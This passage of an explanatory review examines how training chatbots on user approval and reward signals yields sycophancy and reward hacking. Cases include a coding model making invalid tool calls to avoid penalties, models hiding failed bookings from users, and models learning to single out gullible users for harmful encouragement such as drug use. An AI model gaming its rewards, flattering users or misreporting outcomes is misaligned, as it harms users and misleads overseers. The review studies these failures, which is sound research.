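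An occasional mention of goblins does little harm, and OpenAI reports no loss of accuracy or helpfulness. But the case shows that a reward applied to a small part of a product can change the rest of it. If the same reward had favoured flattery, testing only the Nerdy personality would have missed its effect on most users.

### DeepSeek and Grok: approval from other models

Rewarding a model for approval can cause trouble even when the approval doesn't come from users. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward came from a language model that judged pairs of responses, and the company took several precautions against bias. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, it kept only pairs with a clear winner and made sure preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths across the dataset. It also based the reward only on the final summary, to interfere less with the model's reasoning.

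A plot in the supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) shows performance on programming contests falling as the helpfulness reward rose over about 700 training steps. The scale for the share of contest problems solved runs from 0.28 to 0.36, so the fall was at most about eight percentage points. DeepSeek suspects systematic errors in the reward model but doesn't identify one. DeepSeek trained that reward model only on non-reasoning questions, which gave it little basis for rewarding programming skill.

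DeepSeek responded by using preference rewards only in the last 400 steps and by using no learned reward models for reasoning tasks, where programs could check the answers. Using preference rewards for fewer steps leaves less time for a shortcut to spread, but it also limits what the model can learn from a useful reward. DeepSeek doesn't report testing other lengths, so it's unclear whether 400 steps was a good choice.

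xAI also used language models as graders. It says it trained Grok 4.1 with reinforcement learning to improve style, personality, helpfulness and alignment. Users preferred it to the earlier version in about 65% of blind comparisons, according to heise online's *Grok 4.1 aims to be more emotional, creative, and factually accurate*.

Grok 4.1 was more sycophantic than Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a test in which the user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. Grok 4 went along with the user 7% of the time. Grok 4.1 did so 19% of the time when it reasoned first and 23% when it answered directly. On a separate test that pressures a model to lie, the rate of dishonesty rose from 43% for Grok 4 to 49% for Grok 4.1 when it reasoned first and 46% when it answered directly.

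These results resemble the GPT-4o episode, but they don't connect sycophancy to any particular reward. Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 may differ in many ways, and xAI tested the new model with the system prompt it uses in its product, which can also affect the answers. In the model card, xAI also says that it trained Grok 4.1 specifically to be less sycophantic and that this worked. That could be true even though sycophancy rose overall, if other parts of the training added more than this step removed, but xAI gives no measurements from before and after the step.

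### A coding assistant that avoided bad scores

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on the reactions of working programmers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that the company collects billions of tokens from interactions with users, turns their responses into rewards, updates the model and runs a set of tests. Cursor can release a new version every five hours.

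The first shortcut they describe came from how Cursor handled invalid tool calls. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor discarded any example in which it made an invalid call. The model therefore received no penalty for these calls, and it learned to make them on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1 (invented values). On a task with a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. If examples with broken calls are discarded and count as zero, a broken call is the better choice. On a task with an 80% chance of success, an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, so it is better than a broken call. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

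The other shortcut looked more like good behaviour, because programmers do want questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on the code edits Composer made, and Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky, because code it hadn't written could not earn a penalty. Nothing in the reward would eventually make asking score lower than editing, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, after which the rate stabilised.

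Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to hide, since people trying to finish a job will notice when the model doesn't help. That is plausible for code, which either works or doesn't, but less convincing for advice or companionship, where GPT-4o's users rewarded its flattery. Even at Cursor, having real users did not prevent either shortcut, and engineers had to find and repair the faulty rules.

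In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. An edit that remains is a better sign of quality than an immediate click, because the programmer has had some time to test it. Dissatisfied messages are easier to misread, because users also have less to complain about when a model attempts less.

### What each case proves about cause

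To show that a reward caused an unwanted behaviour, a developer needs evidence that the reward gives the behaviour a higher score and that changing the reward changes the behaviour. Without further evidence that something valuable got worse, the behaviour may be only a quirk.

| Case | Reward gives the behaviour a higher score | Changing the reward changes the behaviour | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
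| Meta AI, hearts | Likely: "bye" doubled the chance of a heart in the training data | Yes, across three weights | Helpfulness score |
| ChatGPT, Nerdy | Yes, in 76.2% of datasets | No separate test | None reported |
| Composer, clarifying questions | Yes, through a quirk in the reward rule | Yes, after the repair | Fewer edits |
| Meta's characters, version 12 | Behaviour not identified | Several changes at once | Engagement per active user |
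| DeepSeek-R1 | Behaviour not identified | No comparison reported | Programming contests |
| Grok 4.1 | No reward data | No comparison reported | Sycophancy and honesty |

Meta's heart study has the strongest evidence because the researchers changed only the weight and left the rest of the training alone. They randomly assigned users to the three finished models, which makes the comparison between those models reliable, but Han and colleagues describe only one model for each weight. Two training runs with identical settings can produce different results, as when the Llama model kept its reasoning in one run and guessed in another. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the effect because hearts and goodbyes rose steadily as the weight increased, but measuring the size of the effect would require repeated runs.

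Cursor's repair also serves as a rough experiment, because the editing rate stopped falling after the engineers changed the reward. However, the company was releasing new versions several times a day and doesn't say what else changed. OpenAI has good evidence of which outputs earned a higher reward, but only indirect evidence of how much the reward contributed to the goblins. The DeepSeek and Grok reports show that a score got worse during or after training, but the cause largely has to be inferred.

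Developers choose which failures to publish, so these cases can't show how common the problem is. They probably also overrepresent failures that are easy to count. Developers could easily count "bye", "goblin" and responses with edits in their logs. If a model had become slightly too willing to endorse bad decisions, they would have no such word to search for, and users might be pleased with its answers.

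## Why do users approve of answers that serve them badly later?

People usually rate an answer just after reading it, before they know how well it will work. Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her sister and asks a chatbot to help her reply. It tells her she is in the right and drafts a sharp message. She clicks thumbs-up, sends the message and comes back the next day for help with another. A month later the sisters aren't speaking, and she wishes she had waited.

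A developer who looked only at her clicks and visits would count her as satisfied, but "satisfaction" can mean at least four things.

| Meaning | How a developer could measure it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to a single answer | Thumbs, hearts, choices between paired answers | She likes the draft |
| Continued use | Return visits, time spent | She comes back the next day |
| Considered judgement | Asking her once she knows the outcome | She regrets sending the message |
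| Actual benefit | Comparing her outcome with what a different answer would have led to | She may have lost a sister |

Even a considered judgement can be mistaken. She might blame the message for a rift that was coming anyway, or never learn that her sister had been about to apologise. Actual benefit is even harder to measure, because nobody sees what would have happened after a different answer. Researchers can estimate it by giving different answers to randomly chosen groups and following up with them later. Clicks are much easier to use as a reward because they arrive at once and take almost no effort to collect.

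### A liking for agreement

One reason the four differ is that people enjoy hearing that they were right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often chatbots take the user's side and how this affects the user. They focused on approval of a person's actions and self-image more than on agreement about facts. A chatbot can give this kind of approval while contradicting the user, for example by answering "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you".

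They first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on three sets of prompts. A language model classified each response by whether it endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, and the researchers left out responses that took no clear side.

- On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models' endorsement rate was 48% higher than that of human advisers, who endorsed the action 39% of the time.
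- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. The forum's members had ruled against every one of these posters.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action in 47% of cases.

The article's headline figure is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This is probably a gap in percentage points, since 49 is almost exactly the average of 48, 51 and 47. If so, the models affirmed about 87% of the actions in the general advice set, more than twice the human rate.

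The Reddit comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The researchers picked posts whose writers the forum had condemned, which fixed the human rate at zero, so any adviser who sometimes disagreed with the forum would look sycophantic. But they got similar results with other human judges, and disagreeing with the forum half the time is a lot. Anthropic reports lower rates of sycophancy in ordinary use of its chatbot, Claude, with 9% of chats where people asked for guidance and 25% of those about relationships.

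Cheng's team then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. The table shows the estimated effect of the supportive version, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

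| Measure | Imagined dispute, 804 people | Imagined dispute, 801 people | Real conflict, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the response's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

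In the real conflicts, people who had received support felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends than the others, yet they were 13% more inclined to come back for advice. In letters to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

The supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so readers had little chance to notice what was missing. Many described the supportive chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People thought less of the reply when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced their view of the dispute just as much. Changing the tone from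 warm to neutral made no difference to its influence either.

We can't tell from the experiments whether support made people more stubborn or criticism made them more contrite, because every reply either endorsed the user's actions or disapproved of them. Cheng and colleagues looked at neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. It's also uncertain whether the supportive chatbot did harm in the real conflicts, since some participants may have been in the right and owed nobody an apology. And the experiments measured what people intended to do, in one sitting. Nobody checked whether participants later apologised, returned to the chatbot or changed their minds about its advice.

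### Consequences that arrive after the rating

Conversations in which users report what happened next give a glimpse of those later stages. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, searched real conversations with Claude for three kinds of influence:

- *reality distortion*, in which Claude supports a false or unfounded belief, for example by confirming that a user's family is spying on them
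- *value judgement distortion*, in which the user relies on Claude to decide what is right or wrong, or whether a partner is a bad person
- *action distortion*, in which the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a romantic message exactly as Claude wrote it

A transcript rarely shows whether someone's beliefs or actions changed, so the researchers had a Claude model grade the *potential* for each distortion from none to severe. Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for values and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. These rates come from 1.5 million conversations held during one week in December 2025.

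To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers used a different sample of 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up in 79.8% of all ratings, and did so more often for interactions with moderate or severe potential for distortion in all three categories. The results were mixed for interactions with signs that the distortion had actually taken place.

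| Signs in the conversation | Thumbs-up rate, compared with average |
|---|---|
| Potential for any of the three distortions | Higher |
| The user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| The user had accepted a value judgement that wasn't their own | Much lower |
| The user had acted against their own values | Much lower |

The split in ratings comes largely from how the researchers identified each kind of case, so it doesn't show that people rate bad advice lower once they have acted on it. The signs of a distorted action or value judgement often included regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", and people who regret following an answer will rate it badly. The signs of a distorted belief were remarks like "you've opened my eyes", which come from people who are still pleased because they haven't noticed the harm, so their ratings stayed high.

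Most delayed harm probably never reaches the ratings, because a user who sends a message and regrets it has little reason to reopen the old conversation and click thumbs-down. The researchers found signs of distorted action in only 0.018% of the December conversations and signs of distorted belief in 0.048%, and they consider both figures likely underestimates. They confirmed no cases of distorted value judgement in that sample, so the low rating for this group in the table may rest on very few conversations.

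Asking users again later would reveal many of their regrets, but it would be less effective at finding errors they can't see. Someone who asks whether vague symptoms point to a rare disease usually can't tell a sound answer from a confident wrong one, and may not be able to later either. In one group of about 50 cases, users had come to believe in conspiracies or other distorted versions of reality, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most still held these beliefs and would presumably have rated the chatbot highly.

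Sharma and colleagues caution that a rating applies to the whole conversation, so it doesn't show which answer the user liked, and that nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. They also note that the automated grading is imperfect, although more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. The pattern held in every subject area, so it can't be explained by people rating conversations about relationships more generously than those about software.

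### The few who rate

Users who click to give feedback may also differ from those who don't, and there can be very few of them, as with the hearts on Meta's chatbot. Anthropic warns that its raters were self-selected and may have been more likely to rate unusually good or bad conversations.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 5% of users come mainly for reassurance and rate 2% of the answers they get, while everyone else rates 0.1%. If all users ask equally many questions, the reassurance-seekers supply just over half of the ratings. Now suppose an update raises approval among them from 80% to 90% and lowers it among everyone else from 80% to 75%. The recorded approval rate rises from 80% to about 83%, even though approval among all users falls from 80% to about 76%. To detect the fall, the developer would have to survey a random sample of users, including those who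 never rate answers.

The mix of raters and topics can also change over time, which complicates the comparison in Anthropic's data. The monthly thumbs-up rate rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. The share of rated interactions with potential for distortion also rose, especially after May 2025, so a disproportionate number of them came from months when ratings were higher overall. If these interactions were twice as common from May onwards as before, their thumbs-up rate would be about 0.9 percentage points above the overall average even if users liked them no better than other conversations within each month. This could explain a small difference but not one of several points. The researchers describe checking the comparison by subject area but not by month.

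The rise is hard to interpret. Claude may have become more willing to validate people, or users may have grown more comfortable discussing personal problems with it. Better models may also make fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people submit complaints about broken code and personal conversations make up more of the remaining feedback. The ratings would then change even if Claude handled personal conversations exactly as before.

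### What people use and what they say they want

Social media companies have dealt with a similar problem for longer. Their ranking systems choose posts that a user is likely to click on, reply to or linger over, on the assumption that people engage with what they want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on Twitter.

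In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets chosen for engagement, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they rated the engagement-based selection 0.18 standard deviations lower. The political tweets it chose were also much angrier (by 0.75 standard deviations) and made readers angrier (by 0.37). Twitter's own A/B tests had found that engagement-based ranking increased the time people spent on the site. So it held their attention at least in part with political posts that they said they would rather not see.

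These differences are modest. Engagement was usually a tolerable guide to what people said they wanted, and it went wrong mainly in one area. An average over all tweets would have hidden the problem, just as a chatbot's overall approval rate can hide bad personal advice among many satisfactory answers about spreadsheets.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a ranking based on what people said they wanted, by picking the ten tweets each participant rated highest from the roughly twenty in the study. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and happier. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preferences therefore made the feed calmer, but it might also reinforce what people already believed.

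The small pool of tweets may have contributed to this, because the engagement ranking had chosen about half of them and few may have been civil posts from the other side. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility towards opponents without showing people more from their own side. On Facebook, by contrast, Agan and colleagues, whom Milli's team cite, found that ranking by stated preference reduced the bias towards people of the user's own race or religion.

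Chatbot use is just as difficult to interpret. In the Claude ratings data, mental health conversations made up a larger share of the total in the same months that more of them had potential for distortion (a correlation of 0.92). Both figures rose over the period, and any two rising trends will correlate, so this is weak evidence that people return for the thing that may harm them. Sharma and colleagues point out that the same pattern could appear if users disliked the behaviour everywhere but disliked it less in some areas than in others. The link between hearts and retention at Meta is similarly weak evidence.

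### The case for trusting quick reactions

One could object, with good reason, that users know what they want, and that a company that ignores their ratings is replacing their judgement with its own. Quick feedback works well when people can see the result, as when code fails to run or an answer ignores the question. Users are also willing to complain, since about a fifth of the rated Claude interactions got a thumbs-down. The study of Twitter found no general conflict between engagement and stated preference.

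People may also have good reasons for liking an answer that a researcher would mark down. Someone who has just had a painful argument may want comfort and already know that an apology can wait until tomorrow. Sharma and colleagues accept that high ratings for distorting conversations could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself.

One example makes the objection stronger. It comes from a set of 360 test conversations designed to tempt a model into taking over the user's judgement. A parent has switched off the television, a three-year-old is having a tantrum, and the parent asks whether to allow ten more minutes. Both candidate responses advise the parent to hold firm and suggest similar words. The automated grader rejected the response that gave plain instructions and accepted the one that added "you know your kid and your situation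 best". A parent with a screaming child could sensibly prefer the plain instructions. If many of the conversations in the ratings data were like this, their high scores would be no cause for concern.

Anthropic's reward model, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, also scored the plain instructions higher, at 1.25 against 0.56. Across all 360 conversations, however, choosing the response it scored highest made little difference to the rate of objectionable answers, whereas users appeared to favour such answers in the raw thumbs data.

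Developers who look beyond a user's click are less open to the charge of paternalism if they rely on that user's considered judgement rather than their own idea of what is good for the user. A developer who gives more weight to what the woman thinks a month after the quarrel is still deferring to her, at a time when she knows more. But a chatbot trained to disapprove, like the one in half of the *Science* experiments, would be taking sides in family disputes after hearing from only one party.

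Training on clicks gives extra weight to the people who click most, and their reactions shape the answers that everyone else receives. A person who wants a frank opinion may get a flattering one because other people rewarded flattery.

The chatbot can avoid much of the conflict by giving the user the information they lack and leaving the decision to them. It could tell the woman how the message might sound to her sister and then help her send it anyway. She might like that answer a little less than pure support, but she would be choosing with more information, so the lower rating would be a poor reason to train the model not to give it. The chatbot needs to be firmer about false beliefs. Declining to confirm a delusion will displease the user, perhaps permanently, and the developer has to accept lower approval, both at first and later, to benefit the user.

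Nobody knows how often people would change their minds about an answer they had liked, though both sides of the argument depend on it. The *Science* experiments ended the same day, the Claude study didn't link one person's conversations together, and the Twitter audit took a single snapshot of each feed. Longer studies have looked at related questions. Guess and colleagues changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram for up to three months and found no significant effect on how users felt about their political opponents, which suggests that a momentary reaction may not last. Sharma and colleagues also cite two randomised trials of sustained chatbot use that found no clear long-term benefit to well-being. But no published study appears to have recorded people's first ratings of a chatbot's advice and then followed the same people for months to find out whether they acted on it, how things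 turned out and whether they would still give it a thumbs-up.

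## Can training on approval teach a model to treat a few users differently?

Suppose one person with a gambling habit wants a chatbot to talk them out of the next bet, and another wants permission to place it. A chatbot that can distinguish them can get a thumbs-up from both by giving each the answer they want. A tester who resembled the first person would see only good advice.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the first detailed demonstration, using only simulated users, that training on approval can teach a model to treat a few users differently. A revised version appeared in 2025 at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

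### Four settings with simulated users

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Another language model generated roughly 128,000 conversation openings, so the training never had to repeat one. A third model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Its instructions included what the user wanted, for example that the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend".

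In a batch of 160 conversations, the researchers counted the ten highest-rated as thumbs-up and the ten lowest-rated as thumbs-down. They then applied Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method that needs only single responses marked good or bad, and repeated the process with the updated model.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a habit such as drinking, drug use or theft | Encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
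| Booking | Hiding the fact that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, ignore the error or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on actions | Getting the user to try something risky, which the simulation made enjoyable | Leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a chef who had once overdosed on heroin was nervous about a critic's visit that evening. The trained model told him it was "a great idea to take a small hit". Before training, the model had behaved well almost everywhere, though it gave some bad advice on actions and fairly often agreed with users about politics. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. The same happened with three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

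### Two users in a hundred

In those runs every user rewarded the harmful behaviour, which is especially unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy setting with a mix of users. Some were *gameable*, meaning a chatbot could get good ratings from them by behaving harmfully. The others gave higher ratings to replies that helped them resist the habit. Before each conversation the model saw notes about the user, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

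Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' habits while giving everyone else proper advice. It gave these users about as much harmful advice as it did when they made up a larger share of all users.

A little arithmetic shows why a small share can be enough. Suppose harmful encouragement gains g points of reward with a gameable user and loses l points with anyone else. If p is the probability that the current user is gameable, encouragement pays when

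p × g > (1 − p) × l, or equivalently p > l ÷ (g + l)

With equal gains and losses, p has to exceed 50%. Without any clue about the user, p is only 2%, and honest advice earns more. But suppose the notes contain a telling phrase for 90% of gameable users and 1% of the others. Among users with that phrase, the share who are gameable is

(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 65%

Encouraging everyone with the phrase now pays, although about a third of them wanted honest advice. (The figures are invented.)

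A model can learn to identify gameable users from an arbitrary clue. In one follow-up, with equal numbers of each kind of user, the notes differed only in colour preferences, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the notes described users as gullible, perhaps because describing someone as gullible prompts a safety-trained model to be careful. In another follow-up, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, and the model had to work out the difference during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

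In an online summary of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers suggest that the number of gameable examples matters more than their share. If so, diluting them in a large product offers little protection, since 0.1% of 100 million users is still 100,000 people.

Paid raters are harder to target than users, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. A chatbot with a memory of earlier conversations can draw on a good deal of information about its user.

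Part of the measured difference between users may come from the grading. On milder topics such as over-eating, the language model grading harm counted encouragement as harmful only if its input showed that the user was gullible, so the same reply could count as harmful for one user but not another. This can't explain encouragement to use heroin, and the colour experiment produced harmful behaviour without any mention of gullibility.

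The researchers also asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to reason in writing before it replied. In its reasoning, the model almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme test, the researchers stated in the notes that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die from taking methamphetamine. The model recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts, and in one of them it wrote in its reasoning that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". It produced these justifications even though its training had never used or rewarded written reasoning. They may not reflect how the model arrived at its answers.

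### When the model can't tell who wants what

Most people don't announce that they want validation. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the model can't see which users want it. The researchers used RLVER, a public system that trains empathetic chatbots on the emotional reactions of simulated users, 24.6% of whom privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO and varied that share from zero to 50%.

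They then tested the models on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal disputes, in half of which the forum had found the poster at fault. Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they had done nothing wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this rate at 34% to 36%, and each increase of ten percentage points in the share of validation-seekers raised it by three to four points.

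The model had not lost its ability to judge who was at fault. Zhang and colleagues separated that ability from general leniency with two standard measures. H is the share of blameless posters the model endorses, F is the share of at-fault posters it endorses, and z converts a share into a position on a bell curve:

- discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

The lower the criterion (c), the more readily the model endorses people. Before training, it endorsed 61% of blameless posters (H) and 34% of those at fault (F), which gives a d′ of about 0.69 and a c of about 0.07. Increasing the share of validation-seekers from zero to half lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ by 0.12. From that starting point, these changes correspond to endorsing about 79% of blameless posters and 50% of those at fault. The model still favoured blameless posters, but it had become more lenient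 with both groups.

Asking for honesty hardly helped. When at-fault posters asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong, endorsement still rose by 11 points, compared with 13 points without the request.

When the model could instead see each user's goal during training, it endorsed at least 96% of the people who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other posters who were at fault. Williams and colleagues found the same kind of targeting. A model will flatter the users who reward flattery if it can identify them, and may otherwise flatter everyone a little more.

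By the earlier arithmetic, if a quarter of users seek validation and the model cannot tell which ones, flattering everyone should raise the average reward when the gain from each of those users is more than three times the loss from each of the others. That seems plausible here, because people who wanted to reflect on their behaviour may not have minded some undeserved support very much. The model also rarely challenged users during training, so there were few challenging replies for the reward to reinforce.

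A few users can change the answers that everyone gets if they give deliberately misleading feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users was enough to make a model adopt false claims and repeat them to others.

### Standard tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. In one sycophancy test, the models answer quiz questions with and without a hint about which answer the user favours. In the other, they comment on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution, to see whether their comments become kinder when the user claims to like the work or to have written it.

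Scores worsened slightly for the therapy and politics models when all users were gameable. When 2% were, the therapy model scored about the same as before training. The model trained to give advice on actions became less sycophantic on the tests even though its advice got worse. None of these tests included any sign that the user was gullible, so they didn't trigger the behaviour.

That explanation doesn't cover the models that Zhang and colleagues trained, which were too lenient with everybody. Two tests of related behaviour missed this leniency. The Qwen models' endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 6 to 25 points, but their scores on a standard sycophancy test stayed within about four points of where they started. A test of emotional validation showed no increase either, because it counted a warm reply as validating even if the reply also told the poster what they had done wrong.

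Safety benchmarks run before training may not predict which models will learn to exploit gameable users. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, tested seven benchmarks on 11 models and found that most did not predict this. The sycophancy benchmark was a strong predictor in the advice setting, where the model had to notice from someone's writing style that they wanted validation, but not in the therapy setting.

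### Safety data and a filtering judge

One obvious remedy is to keep training the model on examples of safe behaviour. Williams and colleagues mixed in two public safety datasets, which in some runs made up as much as 75% of the training data. This reduced harm slightly in some settings but did little for therapy talk. Yet it improved the therapy model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was solved.

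The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one with written principles and one that scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed everything above 2. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting, and the reasons it failed varied between settings.

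The judge recognised most of the harmful replies in therapy talk and politics, but the model still learned to produce them, apparently by extrapolating from milder ones that passed the filter. For example, a reply that calls a relapse understandable may earn a better rating than a warning, and training on that preference also makes outright encouragement more likely. By the end of the therapy runs, the judge was rejecting almost every conversation. It would have been more useful as a check on replies before users saw them.

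In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model began talking users out of booking instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The judge could see the error message and had instructions to treat hiding an error as deception, but it still let many of these replies through. A traveller would eventually discover a false booking, but one who had been persuaded to stay at home might never find out that the tool had failed.

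Zhang and colleagues tried penalizing the model for endorsing users who were at fault or who had come to reflect. The results differed between runs with the same settings. One penalty removed the excess endorsement in one run, reduced it in another and had no effect in a third. The researchers don't recommend any of the penalties as a fix.

### Larger models and a different training method

Eshuijs and colleagues trained their 11 models, which had 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, in three of the settings from the 2024 study. Half of the users were gameable. Harmful exploitation of these users tended to fall with model size in therapy talk (rank correlation −0.84) but rise with it in the advice and politics settings (0.81 and 0.72).

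Therapy and advice are similar tasks, so the researchers changed the advice setting step by step to find why larger models were safer only in therapy talk. Telling the model it was a therapist removed the link between size and harm. Larger models became safer than smaller ones only after the researchers also described gameable users' vulnerability in the notes and removed the differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit warning about a vulnerable user, but they are also better at noticing a validation-seeking tone and exploiting it.

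In therapy conversations, two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chatbots, so size alone did not prevent harm. Good behaviour early in training was also an unreliable sign of later behaviour. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no increase in harm during the first half of its training, then became more harmful than two smaller models.

These runs used GRPO, which compares several replies to the same message, whereas the 2024 study selected the best and worst conversations from a large batch. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that GRPO makes it harder for a rare harmful reply to spread. Their runs were also short, with 600 prompts and five replies to each, so longer training might have weakened the models' resistance further.

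### How far the results apply to real products

The researchers instructed some simulated users to reward harmful encouragement, so the experiments test only what training does with such ratings. It is plausible that at least a minority of real people would give them, since Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or decisions. Other parts of the simulations are more artificial. The booking tool always failed, and users who took a dangerous step always enjoyed it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to show that the behaviour can emerge, not how often it would.

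The closest evidence from public models is indirect. Zhang and colleagues compared six released empathetic chatbots with the models they were built from. Five were more likely than those models to endorse posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. But the chatbots differ from the original models in several ways, and only one of the researchers' two predictions held.

Real user feedback contains clues that a model could exploit. At Meta, Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict approval by recognising the type of conversation without judging the answer. The reward model also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. The researchers didn't test whether a chatbot trained on such a reward would single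 out vulnerable people, and no published study appears to have tested this with real feedback.

The main experiments also trained on approval alone, while commercial models are trained on other rewards too. A safety reward could outweigh the approval a model gets for harmful encouragement, even from gameable users, provided its grader detects the harm. GPT-4o-mini often failed to detect it in the booking and advice settings. Han and colleagues described Meta's training on hearts, which combined real reactions with rewards for helpfulness and safety, but the results were averages over many conversations. If a model became harmful in every conversation with 2% of its users and stayed the same with the rest, the overall rate of harmful replies would rise by at most two percentage points.

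## What can be measured during training?

An average can change only slightly even when a few users are seriously harmed. Such harm is even harder to see in the combined training reward, which averages over reward channels as well as prompts. The training logs already record each channel's reward, so plotting them separately takes almost no extra work. Scoring outputs with a second grader, doing extra training runs and measuring the model's internals take more work or compute, but they can reveal failures that the training scores miss.

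### One curve for each channel

When an easy reward takes over, the averages of the individual rewards tend to change in a recognisable order. In the runs that Li and colleagues plotted, the share of responses earning the auxiliary reward rose first, and then correctness fell. When they added together rewards for correctness, brevity and a negative answer, the models learned to be brief before they learned to add the minus sign. Accuracy ended at 4% to 5% of the level reached by training on correctness alone.

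The average score on each reward doesn't show how often responses earn one reward without the other. If half of all responses are correct and 60% are short, the share that are short and wrong could be anything from 10% to 50%. A developer can find the actual share by counting how many rollouts earn each combination of scores. Two pass-or-fail rewards have four combinations, and the one to watch is success on the auxiliary reward without success on the primary one, which in this example is a short, wrong response.

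In the mathematics run that Yuan and colleagues examined, short, tidy wrong answers took over between steps 35 and 40. If every score were 0 or 1, the channel averages at step 35 would be consistent with any share of such answers from zero to 59%, while those at step 40 would imply at least 79%. The averages showed the shortcut clearly only after it had taken over, whereas counting these answers would have shown it spreading.

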